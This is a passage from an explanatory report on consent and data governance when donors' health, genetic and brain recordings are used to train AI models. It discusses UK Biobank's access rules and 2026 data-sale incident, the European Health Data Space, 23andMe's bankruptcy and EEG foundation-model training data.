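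Bruns and Winkler's argument about control uses a fictional donor called Melvin, who rejects a study by accident, on a whim or because a woman leads it. Drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, they argue that respecting autonomy means respecting reflective choices and does not require researchers to act on choices like Melvin's. The same reasoning would allow researchers to enrol a patient who refuses to join a drug trial out of prejudice, which they may not do. Bruns and Winkler acknowledge that O'Neill's point raises a problem for informed consent in general. They are more persuasive when they argue that one person's consent settings cannot control some of the things donors care about, such as whether medicine neglects women's health.

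There are practical objections too. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks*, which discusses a project on athletes' genes, warns that repeated requests for consent may deter some people from joining and cause others to drop out. Donors who receive many similar requests may agree out of habit, a problem known as consent fatigue. If those who stop answering differ from those who continue, the research results become less reliable. People without good internet access may lose the control the system was meant to give them.

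There is little evidence so far that donors would refuse in large numbers. In an Australian genetic screening project that used dynamic consent, about 80% of participants agreed to share their data, according to *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*. In CHRIS, a large health study in northern Italy, only 22 of about 13,000 participants changed their choices between 2011 and 2018, a median of 18 days after first consenting.

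The Italian result could mean that people were content, or that they forgot they had a choice. The choice clearly mattered to one group in the Australian project. Only 32% of participants who had asked about data use, or whose partner had, agreed to sharing for health and medical research, compared with 82% of all participants. The project lasted only about three years. *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study* cites evidence that preferences at enrolment do not reliably predict donors' long-term opinions, which is a reason to let people revise their preferences even if few do so at first.

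Dynamic consent remains mostly at the pilot stage, according to the review *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis* (2026), and broad consent is still the international default. In *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI*, Barnes, Aboy and colleagues (2024) propose a compromise in which donors would give broad consent, a shared digital ledger would record each use of their sample, and a language model would answer their questions about it. Ilse could then find out that a developer had trained on her file, but she would learn nothing about later uses unless the developer also recorded what its customers did.

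### Broad consent in law

Recital 33 of the GDPR lets people consent to "certain areas of scientific research" if the research follows recognised ethical standards. Even before the GDPR, it was unclear how broad these areas could be. Sweden's data protection authority temporarily suspended LifeGene, a large biobank that had already recruited many participants, because it judged that the broad consent did not describe the research adequately. In *Dynamic Consent*, Budin-Ljøsne, Teare and colleagues (2017) use the case to argue that broad consent leaves a biobank vulnerable to changes in regulation.

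The EDPB's draft guidelines on research accept broad consent but not blanket consent, so a form that only mentions "scientific research purposes" is not enough. The controller can define the area of research by field, such as medical research in oncology, or by expected outcome, such as genetic research to find better treatments. Before each project, it must check that the project falls within that area and within what donors can reasonably expect. If not, it should ask donors to consent to that project, which the EDPB calls dynamic consent.

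Controllers must also make up for the missing detail. The EDPB wants them to publish information about each project and give donors a way to receive it, such as a newsletter. They should consider further safeguards, including an independent oversight body and an expiry date for the consent. In the EDPB's example, a network of university hospitals adds patients' treatment data to a research database for five years. After that, the hospitals ask returning patients whether they agree to another five years. An independent ethics committee reviews every project.

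Ilse's form is vaguer than any of these examples. It says only "health research", whereas the hospital network names the medical disciplines it covers. A regulator might find her form's wording too broad for valid consent under the GDPR. But her biobank may not need valid GDPR consent, because it may rely on another lawful basis, such as a task in the public interest. The EDPB distinguishes consent to take part in research, which research ethics may require, from consent as a lawful basis for using data. One signature can count as both only if it meets the conditions for each. Recital 33 covers only scientific research, so the developer can't rely on it if its training run is really product development.

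In the United States, the Common Rule governs federally funded research on people. Researchers previously had to obtain consent for each study or ask an ethics board to waive it. A revision that took effect in January 2019 added a third option, broad consent, as Maloy and Bass (2020) explain in *Understanding Broad Consent*. It lets researchers store and reuse identifiable information and samples, potentially indefinitely, for the types of research described in the consent form. Institutions that offer broad consent must track refusals, because a board cannot later waive consent for someone who refused. But researchers can often avoid these requirements by removing identifiers, since the Common Rule does not generally treat work on de-identified material as research on human subjects.

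In the Seattle Principles, which have no legal force, Barnes, Bledsoe and colleagues prefer broad consent but want forms to routinely tell donors whether companies or researchers abroad may receive their material. When it is unclear whether an old consent covers a new use, they would consider the nature of the research, whether the original description could reasonably include it, whether it brings new or much greater risks, and whether donors are known to have concerns about it. The developer's request does poorly on risk because a ten-year-old form is unlikely to have mentioned memorisation. The Seattle Principles also describe the GDPR as requiring specific consent for research on clinical data. The EDPB's draft, which appeared about two weeks later, is more permissive.

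### A medical record that keeps growing

Many biobanks ask for access to donors' future medical records as well as their current ones. Someone who agrees to this at 25 may have nothing in their record that they would mind researchers seeing. Over the following decades, the record may grow to include a mental illness, an addiction, a sexually transmitted infection or domestic violence. The donor might refuse if asked again, but biobanks rarely ask. Most donors forget that they agreed to take part, so the right to withdraw is of little use to them.

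A biobank could access donors' new identifiable records for only a fixed period, such as five years, and then ask permission to continue. If it could not reach a donor, it would keep their samples and earlier records and lose only the newer information. Researchers could reasonably object that diseases such as dementia take decades to develop, and that people with stigmatised illnesses might be the most likely to refuse. But people with stigmatised illnesses also have the most at stake, which is a reason to ask them.

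Ilse's file now includes her suspected epilepsy, which was not in her records when she gave her consent. A developer that trains on her current file will use that information.

### What donors understand and want

Donors tend to remember what they donated better than the uses they agreed to. *Incorporating biobanking into the future of healthcare* reports a survey at a Canadian hospital in which 87% of biobank participants recalled discussing the donation of biological material. Only 48% recalled that other hospitals or universities might use their samples, and 20% recalled that for-profit drug companies might. Yet 78% felt the discussion had given them a sufficient understanding.

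People may be willing to donate without knowing much about biobanks. *Attitudes of blood and plasma donors towards biobanking for longitudinal health research* reports a survey of 409 donors, of whom 73% had never heard of a biobank or were not sure whether they had. After reading a definition, 99% said they would definitely or probably let a biobank keep what was left of their donations. They had already chosen to give blood or plasma, so the general public may be more reluctant.

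Survey results differ on which consent model people prefer. Bruns and Winkler cite a study of German cancer patients in which most preferred broad consent to study-specific consent. In Latvia, where biobanks use broad consent, most respondents wanted information about each study that used their samples, according to *Public awareness of and attitudes towards research biobanks in Latvia*. Patients who hope that research will help people like them may be more willing than the public to trust researchers.

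The most detailed recent evidence comes from UK Biobank, which recruited half a million people between 2006 and 2010. Participants agreed to give UK Biobank access to their medical records, and it later wanted to use tissue that hospital laboratories had kept from biopsies. In an internal survey, about half the respondents had not realised that their records might include tissue. The regulator, the Human Tissue Authority, thought further consent might be necessary because donors could be surprised.

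In *The research relationship*, Thompson, Lyle and colleagues (2025) report putting the question to 94 participants in 12 focus groups. Many participants had not known about the tissue or could not remember what they had signed, but they supported the use and did not want UK Biobank to ask them again. They thought the biobank should decide which research to allow, and worried that repeated requests would waste money and drive people away. Thompson and colleagues conclude that donors see consent as the start of a relationship, and that maintaining that relationship matters more than the wording of the form.

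The study is good evidence that surprised donors do not always object, but weaker evidence that donors will trust a biobank with anything. The volunteers were probably among the more engaged participants, 90 of the 94 were white, and a member of UK Biobank's staff attended every group to answer questions. Some of the researchers worked for UK Biobank or advised it on ethics. Participants' reasons for their trust included ethical review and not having noticed any scandal, so a serious dispute over who received the data could change their minds. They were also discussing medical research on stored tissue rather than a commercial AI model.

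Donors are somewhat less willing to share their samples with companies or with researchers in other countries, according to studies cited in the Seattle Principles. There is less evidence about attitudes to AI. *Public Awareness of and Attitudes Toward the Use of AI in Pathology* describes a survey of about 1,500 people in the UK, which included questions on using de-identified health data and tissue images to develop AI for cancer care. Respondents answered on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Any support they expressed was for tools that help doctors treat cancer, and few could have been thinking of a general-purpose model.

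## Who controls later uses of health and genetic data

When a donor gives broad consent, someone else has to decide which studies it covers. Biobanks usually give this job to an access committee, which reviews applications from researchers. If the committee approves a project, the researchers' institution signs a contract. The researchers then either receive a copy of the data or analyse them on a secure computer system that the biobank controls.

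UK Biobank, a charity, accepts applications to use its data from universities, governments, charities and companies around the world. But in April 2026 it learned that data from approved projects were on sale on a Chinese website.

### One application, step by step

Suppose that Ilse's biobank follows UK Biobank's rules, and the developer asks for several hundred thousand files, including hers, to train its disease-prediction model. UK Biobank (2026) set out the procedure in a report by its Oversight Committee:

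1. Eligibility. Staff check that the developer has a record of legitimate health research, and run the company and its researchers through sanctions-checking software.
2. Application. The developer summarises the project, confirms that it is health-related and in the public interest, and states which data it needs.
3. Review. Ethicists from Ethox, an Oxford research centre, look at the application. The access committee can also ask an ethics committee or a panel of participants for advice. The project needs no ethics approval of its own, because the biobank's general approval covers it.
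4. Contract. The developer signs a three-year agreement whose terms it cannot negotiate. It may use the data only for the approved project and may not sell them or pass them on.
5. Follow-up. The developer reports every year. At the end, the biobank compares its publications and patents with the project it approved.

UK Biobank would probably approve the developer's application, because a commercial motive is no obstacle and predicting disease is health research. Reviewers might never learn that the developer plans to let customers adapt the model, perhaps to price life insurance. According to *Annex 4B* (2026), a list of questions from medConfidential, a British group that campaigns for medical confidentiality, UK Biobank's public application form shrank from three and a half pages to one in 2025. Applicants confirm that their research "ultimately aims to improve human health". medConfidential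 argues that a committee cannot take account of information that applicants are never asked to provide. Reviewers can still ask for it, but they need some reason to do so.

UK Biobank has also broadened the purposes it approves. At first it gave researchers a specific dataset for a question they had stated in advance. In 2016 and 2017, once it had genetic data on its participants, it began to release more general datasets for exploratory work. This change suits machine learning, which searches for patterns nobody has specified, but it leaves the biobank with a less specific purpose to compare the finished work with.

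### Whether the weights may leave

The contract stops the developer from passing on Ilse's file but allows some sharing of the trained model. Under UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, the developer owns the weights and may give the model to third parties on terms it considers reasonable, unless the model could reproduce participants' records, generate equivalent synthetic ones or otherwise substitute for the data. The developer must also return a copy of the weights to UK Biobank, which can offer it to other approved researchers. Researchers may not put participants' data into publicly available generative models.

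These conditions are about leaks, and the developer itself assesses whether its model meets them. If the developer concludes that the model does not reveal anyone's records, the policy does not restrict how its customers use it. An insurer that could not get Ilse's file could therefore license a model trained on that file.

The policy treats leaks as a smaller risk than the Oversight Committee did. The committee saw "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a trained model to reproduce participants' data, and wanted a faster review of the risk.

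Other British platforms are stricter. Under Genomics England's *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models*, researchers can train models inside the platform and export suitable results, but not the models. UK LLC (2025), which gives researchers access to data from long-running population studies, also banned exporting models, citing the risk of disclosing participants' data. By May, UK LLC (2026) had also stopped researchers from bringing in pretrained models. A team that wants to add AI to an approved project there needs new ethics approval and ultimately a new application. HIC Services' *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* describes a middle course, in which staff assess how likely a model is to reveal data and look for ways to reduce the risk.

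medConfidential would keep the models in. In medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the group argues that researchers can test a model inside the platform and then publish what they learned from it, such as which patients do better on a particular drug. This works if the model is a means to a medical finding. But if the model is the product, as in the developer's case, doctors have to be able to run it. Under a ban on exports they would have to send their patients' details to the biobank's platform, which would turn a research facility into a medical service. The biobank would at least know about every use and could refuse some of them.

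### From downloads to a platform

UK Biobank originally relied on contracts alone. From 2012 it let approved researchers download data without names, addresses or other direct identifiers, provided they kept the data secure and deleted them when the project ended. In 2021 it opened a secure platform to all researchers because whole genomes were too large to send out. By mid-2024 more than 4,000 projects had downloaded data, and that year UK Biobank made the platform the default for all other data.

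The change did not remove the copies that institutions had already downloaded. In its June 2026 report, UK Biobank estimated that it had allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data before the change. About 700 had not confirmed deleting their copies, and about 200 had exemptions from the new rule.

The platform blocked downloads of the original files, but researchers could still export their own results, which nobody checked. Someone could therefore alter a table of participants' records and export it as if it were their own results. UK Biobank knew about this and was buying an automated checking system. It estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff.

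Many British data custodians use a framework called the Five Safes, which covers data, projects, people, settings and outputs. UK Biobank counted its contract as the safe setting and its review of publications as the check on outputs. medConfidential objects in *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* that the official definitions require a secure environment and the screening of outputs. The objection is right, because a contract gives the biobank a claim against someone who takes the data but does not stop them from taking it. medConfidential had already raised the apparent lack of output checks in March 2026, in its *Annex 4*.

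### The dispute over approved projects

Critics of UK Biobank also objected to projects that followed the rules. In October 2024 The Guardian reported that Heliospect Genomics, an American start-up that offered to screen embryos for predicted IQ, had used UK Biobank data. The company's application had described improving the prediction of complex traits but not mentioned embryos. UK Biobank considered the use consistent with its access conditions. That month, in *A message to our participants* (2024), it defended its vetting, contracts and annual checks under a heading about "unfounded claims" in the newspaper.

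If UK Biobank was right that its conditions allowed the company's use of the data, the case is more troubling than a breach of those conditions would have been. Participants agreed to health research, but the company used what it learned from their data in a service that many of them might have refused to support.

medConfidential's list of March 2026 revived such complaints. It argued that AI companies and start-ups working on longevity had driven much of the recent growth in applications, and that UK Biobank barely checked who they were. One approved applicant had a website offering AI services to the finance, insurance and oil industries, two employees, and a registered office at a house in California. This does not prove that the applicant misused anything, since two people can do real research from a house. But participants might reasonably expect someone to have asked what an insurance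 business had to do with it.

UK Biobank no longer accepts applications from insurance companies, according to Yale School of Public Health's *UK Biobank*. medConfidential complains that UK Biobank first denied there was a problem and then announced the change in a newsletter. The new rule excludes insurers only as applicants, so a technology company that sells models to insurers could still apply.

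In a separate dispute, The Guardian reported on 14 March 2026 that researchers had accidentally posted UK Biobank participants' data online along with their computer code. medConfidential puts the number of such incidents at more than 500. UK Biobank replied that it had introduced compulsory training and daily automated scans, and had suspended a major American university over one researcher's carelessness.

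### Data for sale

A month later, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that participants' data were on sale on Xianyu, a marketplace for private sellers owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Staff looked at more than 160 listings, most of which offered either help with analysis or statistics that anyone could download. Three appeared to offer individual participants' records, and the seller in one of these claimed to have records for all 500,000 participants.

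UK Biobank traced the records to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In one case, the hospital blamed a postgraduate outside the project who had used a colleague's login. In another, a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. The remaining case is still unexplained. UK Biobank relied on the hospitals for these explanations and could not verify them.

Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank banned the hospitals. The minister Murray (2026), in *2026 Statement on UK Biobank Data*, told the House of Commons that UK Biobank had also closed the platform to everyone, at the government's request, until it could prevent such downloads. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, but a contractor working for it obtained a set of individual records linked to one of the listings, so at least one seller could supply data.

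The Oversight Committee made nine recommendations in June, including a full review of access procedures, audits to make sure that old downloads had been deleted, checks on everything leaving the platform, and research into whether newer AI models make it easier to identify participants. UK Biobank apologised and accepted all nine. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought the report balanced security and research well, but wanted the study of identification repeated as AI improves.

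medConfidential called the report "neither comprehensive nor forensic". The committee had interviewed seven executives and two participants in one day, with UK Biobank's own lawyer as its secretary, and its terms of reference left out the 500 earlier exposures. The last criticism is the strongest, because those exposures had the same underlying cause: copies of the data were in too many hands. medConfidential goes too far, though, when it infers from the deletion figures that about half of UK Biobank's customers never confirm deletion. UK Biobank did not say whether the 700 institutions were among the 1,500.

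By 22 May, only 158 of the roughly 425,000 people UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they wanted to withdraw. Earlier news stories about access by Chinese researchers had led to 166 withdrawals, and stories about insurers to 31. Most participants apparently still trusted UK Biobank or did not care enough to act. But withdrawals are a poor measure of whether participants approved of particular projects, since they could not withdraw from one project without withdrawing from all the others.

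In July, the government published the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), which applies the Five Safes to genetic data, according to BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*. UK Biobank announced a phased reopening from September, with no downloads of results at first, limited manual checks later in the year and automated checks by early 2027 (*UKB-RAP*). The reopening was delayed, and on 22 October UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the health data controllers, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). A briefing for researchers on the staged reopening is due on 16 December (University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026)).

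The new checks should make it much harder to export a disguised table. They may be less effective for models, because a file of weights contains no rows of participants for a checker to find, even if the model has memorised some of those rows.

### When a company changes hands

Some of the largest genetic collections belong to companies with no access committee of this kind. 23andMe sold home DNA tests to about 15 million people, many of whom only wanted to learn about their ancestry. Most customers also agreed to let the company use their data for research. In 2018, the drug company GSK invested $300 million in 23andMe as part of a deal to search for new medicines.

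23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and its customers' data was among its most valuable assets. American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data if the company's privacy policy forbids it. But 23andMe's policy allowed the company to transfer data in a bankruptcy, as long as the same policy still applied to it. A court-appointed privacy ombudsman recommended asking customers for separate consent, and more than two dozen states went to court to argue that the company needed that consent. By June, about 1.9 million customers had asked 23andMe to delete their data.

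The drug company Regeneron offered $256 million for 23andMe. A non-profit organisation led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, then offered $305 million, and the judge approved its purchase at the end of June. Both bidders had promised to keep the existing privacy policy, so the stated purposes would have been the same whichever won.

Many customers cared who held their data as well as what the policy allowed. A stated purpose doesn't determine who will hold the data next, and a new owner can change the policy. The GDPR gives more protection, because a buyer that wants to use the data for a new purpose must still meet the rules on compatible use. Broad consent is especially vulnerable to a change of owner. Ilse agreed to let a particular institution and its ethics committee judge future studies, so a buyer that kept the wording of her form but replaced the committee would change most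 of what she agreed to.

### The European Health Data Space

Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which came into force in March 2025, sets up the European Health Data Space and lists the permitted purposes for secondary use of health data. Hospitals, biobanks and other organisations that hold health data will have to make them available for these purposes and will not need patients' consent.

A national health data access body will decide on each application. It must check that the purpose is on the list and that the applicant needs the data it requests. If so, it issues a permit for up to ten years, which it can extend once. The applicant then works inside a secure environment and may take out only non-personal data. A developer could therefore take out a trained model's weights only if they contained no personal data, which is often hard to establish.

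The permitted purposes are public health, policymaking, official statistics, teaching in health and care, scientific research, and improving care. Only public bodies may use the data for the first three. Scientific research includes developing products and services, and training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including AI systems. The research must contribute to public health or to the quality and safety of care, and aim to benefit people such as patients and health workers.

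The regulation also bans using the data to make decisions that harm the people concerned, to set worse terms for jobs, insurance or loans, to advertise, or to develop harmful products such as tobacco or weapons. Violations can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The list gives different answers from the consent form that Ilse signed:

| Use of Ilse's biobank file | Her consent form | European Health Data Space |
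| --- | --- | --- |
| University study of epilepsy | Covered | Permitted |
| Commercial disease-prediction model | Unclear | Permitted if it meets the research conditions |
| Teaching medical students | Probably not covered | Permitted |
| Government health statistics | Probably not covered | Permitted for public bodies |
| Setting her insurance premium | Not covered | Prohibited |

The regulation resolves the uncertainty about the developer's request in the developer's favour. Her form does not mention AI or commercial products, but an access body would not treat that as an objection. To object, she would have to opt out. She could do so at any time, without giving a reason, and could change her mind later.

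Countries need not let people opt out of companies' use of their data while still allowing universities to use it, so Ilse might have to give up supporting epilepsy research to keep her data out of a commercial model. Opting out does not affect permits that an access body has already issued. Countries may override the opt-out for certain important public purposes, but they may also add stricter safeguards for genetic and biobank data, so her protection will depend partly on Belgian law.

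Most of these rules apply from 26 March 2029. Genetic data and data from research cohorts follow in March 2031.

### What committees and permits can catch

Expert reviewers can protect donors in ways that consent cannot. They can check whether an applicant is under sanctions or has ever done medical research, which Ilse could not easily find out. A committee can also withhold every donor's file from an insurer, while Ilse can withhold only her own. Under the European rules, an access body must reject a prohibited use even if every donor would have agreed to it.

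But reviewers make their main decision before the project starts. Inoue and Viberg Johansson, in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, point out that review before access could not by itself have prevented the sale listings on Xianyu. They call for "continuous governance", with usage logs, audits and someone responsible for acting on the findings. They suggest that model training may need closer oversight than routine uses. Their proposal fits a secure platform well, but it is harder to apply to a model that has left the platform, because the biobank has no logs of what customers do with it.

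The European list has a similar weakness. The ban on setting insurance terms restricts what people do with data they obtained under a permit. An insurer that buys a finished model and runs it on its own customers' answers may never handle those data, so it is unclear whether the ban would apply. An access body could ask the developer about its likely customers and refuse the permit if they included insurers. It would have much less power if the developer started selling to insurers later.

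Researchers trained the AI model Foresight inside an NHS platform on the health records of 57 million people in England, including GP records collected for research on COVID-19. In 2025 doctors' organisations objected that nobody had told them about this use, and NHS England paused the project. In *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)* (2026), medConfidential makes a related objection to the government's decision to give GP records from the pandemic to UK Biobank. That case is less clear. UK Biobank's participants had agreed to let it use their medical records, but the NHS had gathered this copy for a narrower purpose.

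The safeguards around Foresight did not stop the researchers from training a general model on data meant for pandemic research. But the model was still inside the platform when the doctors objected, so NHS England could stop all use of it by closing one project. Under UK Biobank's policy, a developer that judged its model safe to share could have given it to customers by then.

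## How brain recordings become training data

Ilse's neurologist read her EEG for signs of epilepsy and wrote down a conclusion. The company pretraining the brain foundation model wants the signal, from as many people as possible, and doesn't need the conclusion.

An EEG picks up the small voltages that reach the scalp when many neurons in the outer layer of the brain are active together. It produces one wavy line per electrode. Clinicians have read these lines for decades, as *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) explains. A neurologist looks for the discharges that confirm epilepsy, and a sleep technician assigns a sleep stage to each 30-second segment of the night. An EEG shows precisely when brain activity occurs but only roughly where, and the electrical signals from a clenched jaw can obscure those from the brain.

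Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen levels, which rise and fall with the activity of nearby neurons. It locates activity much better than EEG, but a scanner may take only one image every two seconds, and the blood responds several seconds after the neurons do. The person also has to lie still inside a large machine, so fMRI data come from hospitals and laboratories, while consumer headsets can record EEG at home.

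### Learning by filling in gaps

Older models of brain signals learned from labels. For example, an expert marked each stretch of a recording "seizure" or "no seizure", and the model learned to tell the two apart.

A brain foundation model needs no labels for pretraining. In *BrainWave*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2024) cut the signal from each electrode into one-second patches and measured each patch's strength at different frequencies. They hid some of the patches and trained the model to reconstruct them from the rest. With enough training, the model learns how brain signals usually behave without being given labels such as "seizure". A developer can then fine-tune it with a small labelled dataset. According to *EEG-FM-Compass* (2026), a survey of 55 EEG models, hiding and reconstructing data is the dominant pretraining method.

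A model can get good at this exercise by learning the wrong things, such as predictable background activity or the quirks of a particular machine. *EEG-JEPA* (2026) trained a model to predict an abstract summary of the hidden stretch instead of its raw signal. The model's average accuracy across 14 tasks rose from 40% to 50% with the same training data.

### How much data, and whose

According to Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026) in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, a conventional epilepsy detector might learn from about 80 hours of EEG. BrainWave learned from 40,907 hours of recordings, some made with electrodes inside the skull, from 15,997 people ranging from babies to those over 90. BrainLM, an fMRI model, used 6,700 hours of scans. The model in *REVE* used more than 60,000 hours of EEG from 25,000 people.

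For *LaBraM at Scale* (November 2026), researchers in Shanghai assembled 79,910 hours of brain recordings from 505 datasets. Most of the growth over their previous collection came from intensive care. They increased their use of I-CARE from 1,657 hours to 28,583. I-CARE holds recordings of patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, who could not have consented when the recording began.

Hanley and colleagues expect demand for brain data to keep growing because models improve with more of it. *LaBraM at Scale* offers more mixed evidence. Its largest model had 1.97 billion parameters (the individual weights), but the model that performed best after fine-tuning had only 46 million and was trained on the middle-sized collection. The paper estimates that a model of that size stops benefiting from more data at around 40,000 hours. Variety seemed to help more than volume, since models trained on fewer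 hours from more sources beat models trained on more hours from nine sources. Developers therefore have a reason to combine recordings from many settings, even if they don't need every hour.

Developers may also need restricted clinical recordings less than they think. Four clinical archives supplied over 80% of the hours of recordings used to train REVE. In *EEGDash Corpus*, Shahi, Aristimunha and Delorme (2026) retrained a version of the model without those archives, using 14,075 hours that anyone may redistribute. With the pretrained weights frozen, it scored 0.331 on seven tasks, against 0.333 for the original, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After fine-tuning, it did somewhat worse than the original, scoring 0.273 against a published 0.325. The reduction in data is also smaller than the reduction in hours, because research caps have more electrodes than clinical ones. The open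 collection was about 79% as large as the original when counted in the units the model reads.

The fMRI results are similar. In *Open-fMIND* (2026), a model pretrained on open scans performed nearly as well as one pretrained on scans from UK Biobank. A company that says it needs Ilse's EEG should therefore have to show what her hospital's recordings add. A company building a seizure detector may be able to do so, because the open EEG collection contains little clinical data and the retrained model scored lower at detecting seizures, though that result was noisy.

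### The Temple archive

Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia recorded EEGs to diagnose and treat its patients. Its archive now covers more than 14,000 patients, and Hanley and colleagues date the recordings to the early 2000s. The university removed identifying details and offered the recordings to other researchers, who used them to build and compare seizure detectors.

Brain foundation models then made a large archive without consistent labels much more valuable. Temple's archive supplied 23,653 of the 25,067 hours in the smallest *LaBraM at Scale* collection, and BrainWave used it too. *Systematic review of self-supervised foundation models for brain network representation using electroencephalography* (Portmann and Morishima, 2026) found that the field relied heavily on the archive.

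Companies later trained models on the Temple recordings too. According to Hanley and colleagues, Emotiv, which sells EEG headsets and works in consumer wellness and neuromarketing, pretrained a model on the recordings and its own data. Neurosity, another headset maker, released a model built on Temple data and probably on recordings from its own device.

Neither company is known to have broken any rule. American health privacy law generally stops applying to records once a hospital has de-identified them. Temple requires users to register and forbids them to share the recordings, but developers have published models trained on those recordings for anyone to download. Each step had a reasonable justification, and together they took a patient's seizure recording from a hospital ward to a neuromarketing company. Under the GDPR, Emotiv would have had to show either that the recordings were truly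 anonymous or that its use was compatible with the original purpose of treating the patients, and compatibility would be very hard to show.

### Whether labels ever limited reuse

Hanley and colleagues argue that technical limits once gave brain data "a kind of structural protection" by keeping its reuse close to its original purpose. A model could learn only the task for which somebody had labelled the data, so developers used seizure recordings to build seizure detectors, which patients might have expected. Self-supervised training, in which a model learns to reconstruct hidden parts of the data, removes this protection because developers can use any recording and choose the application later.

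This protection was never very reliable. A company could always pay neurologists to label old recordings for a new condition. Many recordings also come with the patient's age, sex or diagnosis, and any of these can serve as a label for a task the patient never heard about. Labels also don't control who uses the finished model, so the same seizure detector can alert a nurse or help an employer reject a driver. Researchers reused Havasupai blood samples to study schizophrenia and migration without a general-purpose model.

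The need for labels made new uses expensive. Experts can spend days reviewing recordings to find a few minutes of relevant activity. An epilepsy archive was almost worthless to a company building an attention monitor for offices, because nobody had labeled whether the patients were attentive.

Pretraining has reduced the need for labelled data but not removed it. Yuan and colleagues tested whether BrainWave could distinguish adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from adults without it, using eight labelled snippets from each group. It scored 90 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. For depression it scored almost 90, close to the 91.5 it reached with full training. These are striking results, from small datasets of 79 and 64 people. The advantage is smaller elsewhere. In *LaBraM at Scale*, the most successful new models beat two small conventional networks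 on 16 of 23 tasks, and no earlier foundation model did so on more than 12. Portmann and Morishima concluded that the field still lacked a model that generalises well.

Hanley and colleagues are right that something important has changed, but the bigger change is that a company with a new use for brain data no longer needs the archive. It can download a pretrained model and adapt it with a few labelled examples from its own customers, just as an insurer could adapt a disease model without Ilse's biobank file.

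### Three datasets, three sets of terms

Suppose the company trains one model on three collections, in an example adapted from Hanley and colleagues:

- **Epilepsy recordings.** The patients agreed to medical research.
- **Meditation recordings.** Users of a headset accepted terms of service that allow almost any reuse.
- **Memory study.** The volunteers agreed to research on treatments for cognitive decline.

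Hanley and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers follow the strictest terms of any dataset in the mixture, particularly if people explicitly limited how their data could be used. They also recommend avoiding older datasets whose terms were written without such training in mind, unless developers get new permission or have a strong justification.

The choice of rule decides what the company may do with its model:

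| Rule | Research on detecting seizures | Research on treating dementia | Office attention monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loosest terms apply | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Terms of the largest collection apply (here, epilepsy) | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| Strictest terms apply | Barred | Allowed | Barred |
| Separate model for each use | Allowed, without the memory study | Allowed, with all three | Allowed, with the meditation recordings only |

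Applying the loosest terms would let a headset company's terms of service override what hospital patients agreed to. Using the terms of the largest collection is arbitrary, because a developer could change which terms apply by adding more hours of recordings from another collection.

The strictest-terms rule protects people much better, but it would prevent the model from being used to study epilepsy, even though the epilepsy patients whose recordings trained it agreed to medical research. The rule can also be impossible to apply: if a fourth collection allowed only sleep research, no use would satisfy all four sets of terms. *LaBraM at Scale* drew on 505 datasets, which leaves more room for such conflicts. The rule also gives developers a reason to leave out studies with careful consent forms and keep the ones with vague terms.

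Training separate models best matches what each group agreed to. It takes more computing, but the amount is modest at this scale. Shahi and colleagues needed 23 to 30 hours on 16 processors for each training run. They also built their collection so that developers can select datasets by their licence terms. Anyone who uses all 77 datasets must obey every licence, including one that bans commercial use, but leaving out the dataset with that licence removes the ban.

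However, 52 of the 77 datasets carry a licence that waives copyright, and a developer can't tell from it what the participants agreed to. The "almost any reuse" that the meditation users accepted might also not count as a specified purpose in Europe. The developer would have to check the original consent for each dataset before deciding which model it could go into. For a model that already exists, the strictest-terms rule is a reasonable stopgap, because nobody can easily tell which recordings gave it which abilities.

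### Tuning speech models on brain scans

Researchers have also used brain data to improve non-medical AI. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) used fMRI scans of eight people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. They fine-tuned three speech models to predict a listener's brain responses from the audio, a method they call brain-tuning.

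Two of the three models then predicted new responses in the brain's language regions about 30% better than before, but the third did not improve significantly. All three got better at most of the speech tasks, such as identifying the sounds in a clip, but not consistently at recognising emotions. The benefits disappeared when the researchers paired the stories with the wrong brain responses, so the models had learned something from the real scans.

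In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) tuned a speech model on brain recordings from three people together. The tuned model needed about a fifth as much data as the untuned one to predict a new person's brain responses equally well, and with all the data its predictions were up to 50% better. But on two speech tasks, it only matched a model tuned on the internal representations of Llama 2, an ordinary text model. Text models are much easier to obtain than brain scans, so the results on these tasks are a weak argument for scanning more people.

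These experiments are very far from frontier training. The speech models had about 90 million parameters, nearly 80 times fewer than the version of Llama 2 in the comparison, which is itself small and old by current standards. In the 2024 experiments, the benefit also shrank as the models got larger. These results give frontier labs little reason to start collecting brain data. Hanley and colleagues worry that treating brain data as a general resource for AI will encourage companies to collect more of it, and that could still happen.

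### What models can read from the brain

The most impressive decoding requires surgically implanted electrodes. These have let people with paralysis produce text by attempting to write, and research published in 2025 extended this work to inner speech. The systems need a willing user and must be trained for that user's brain.

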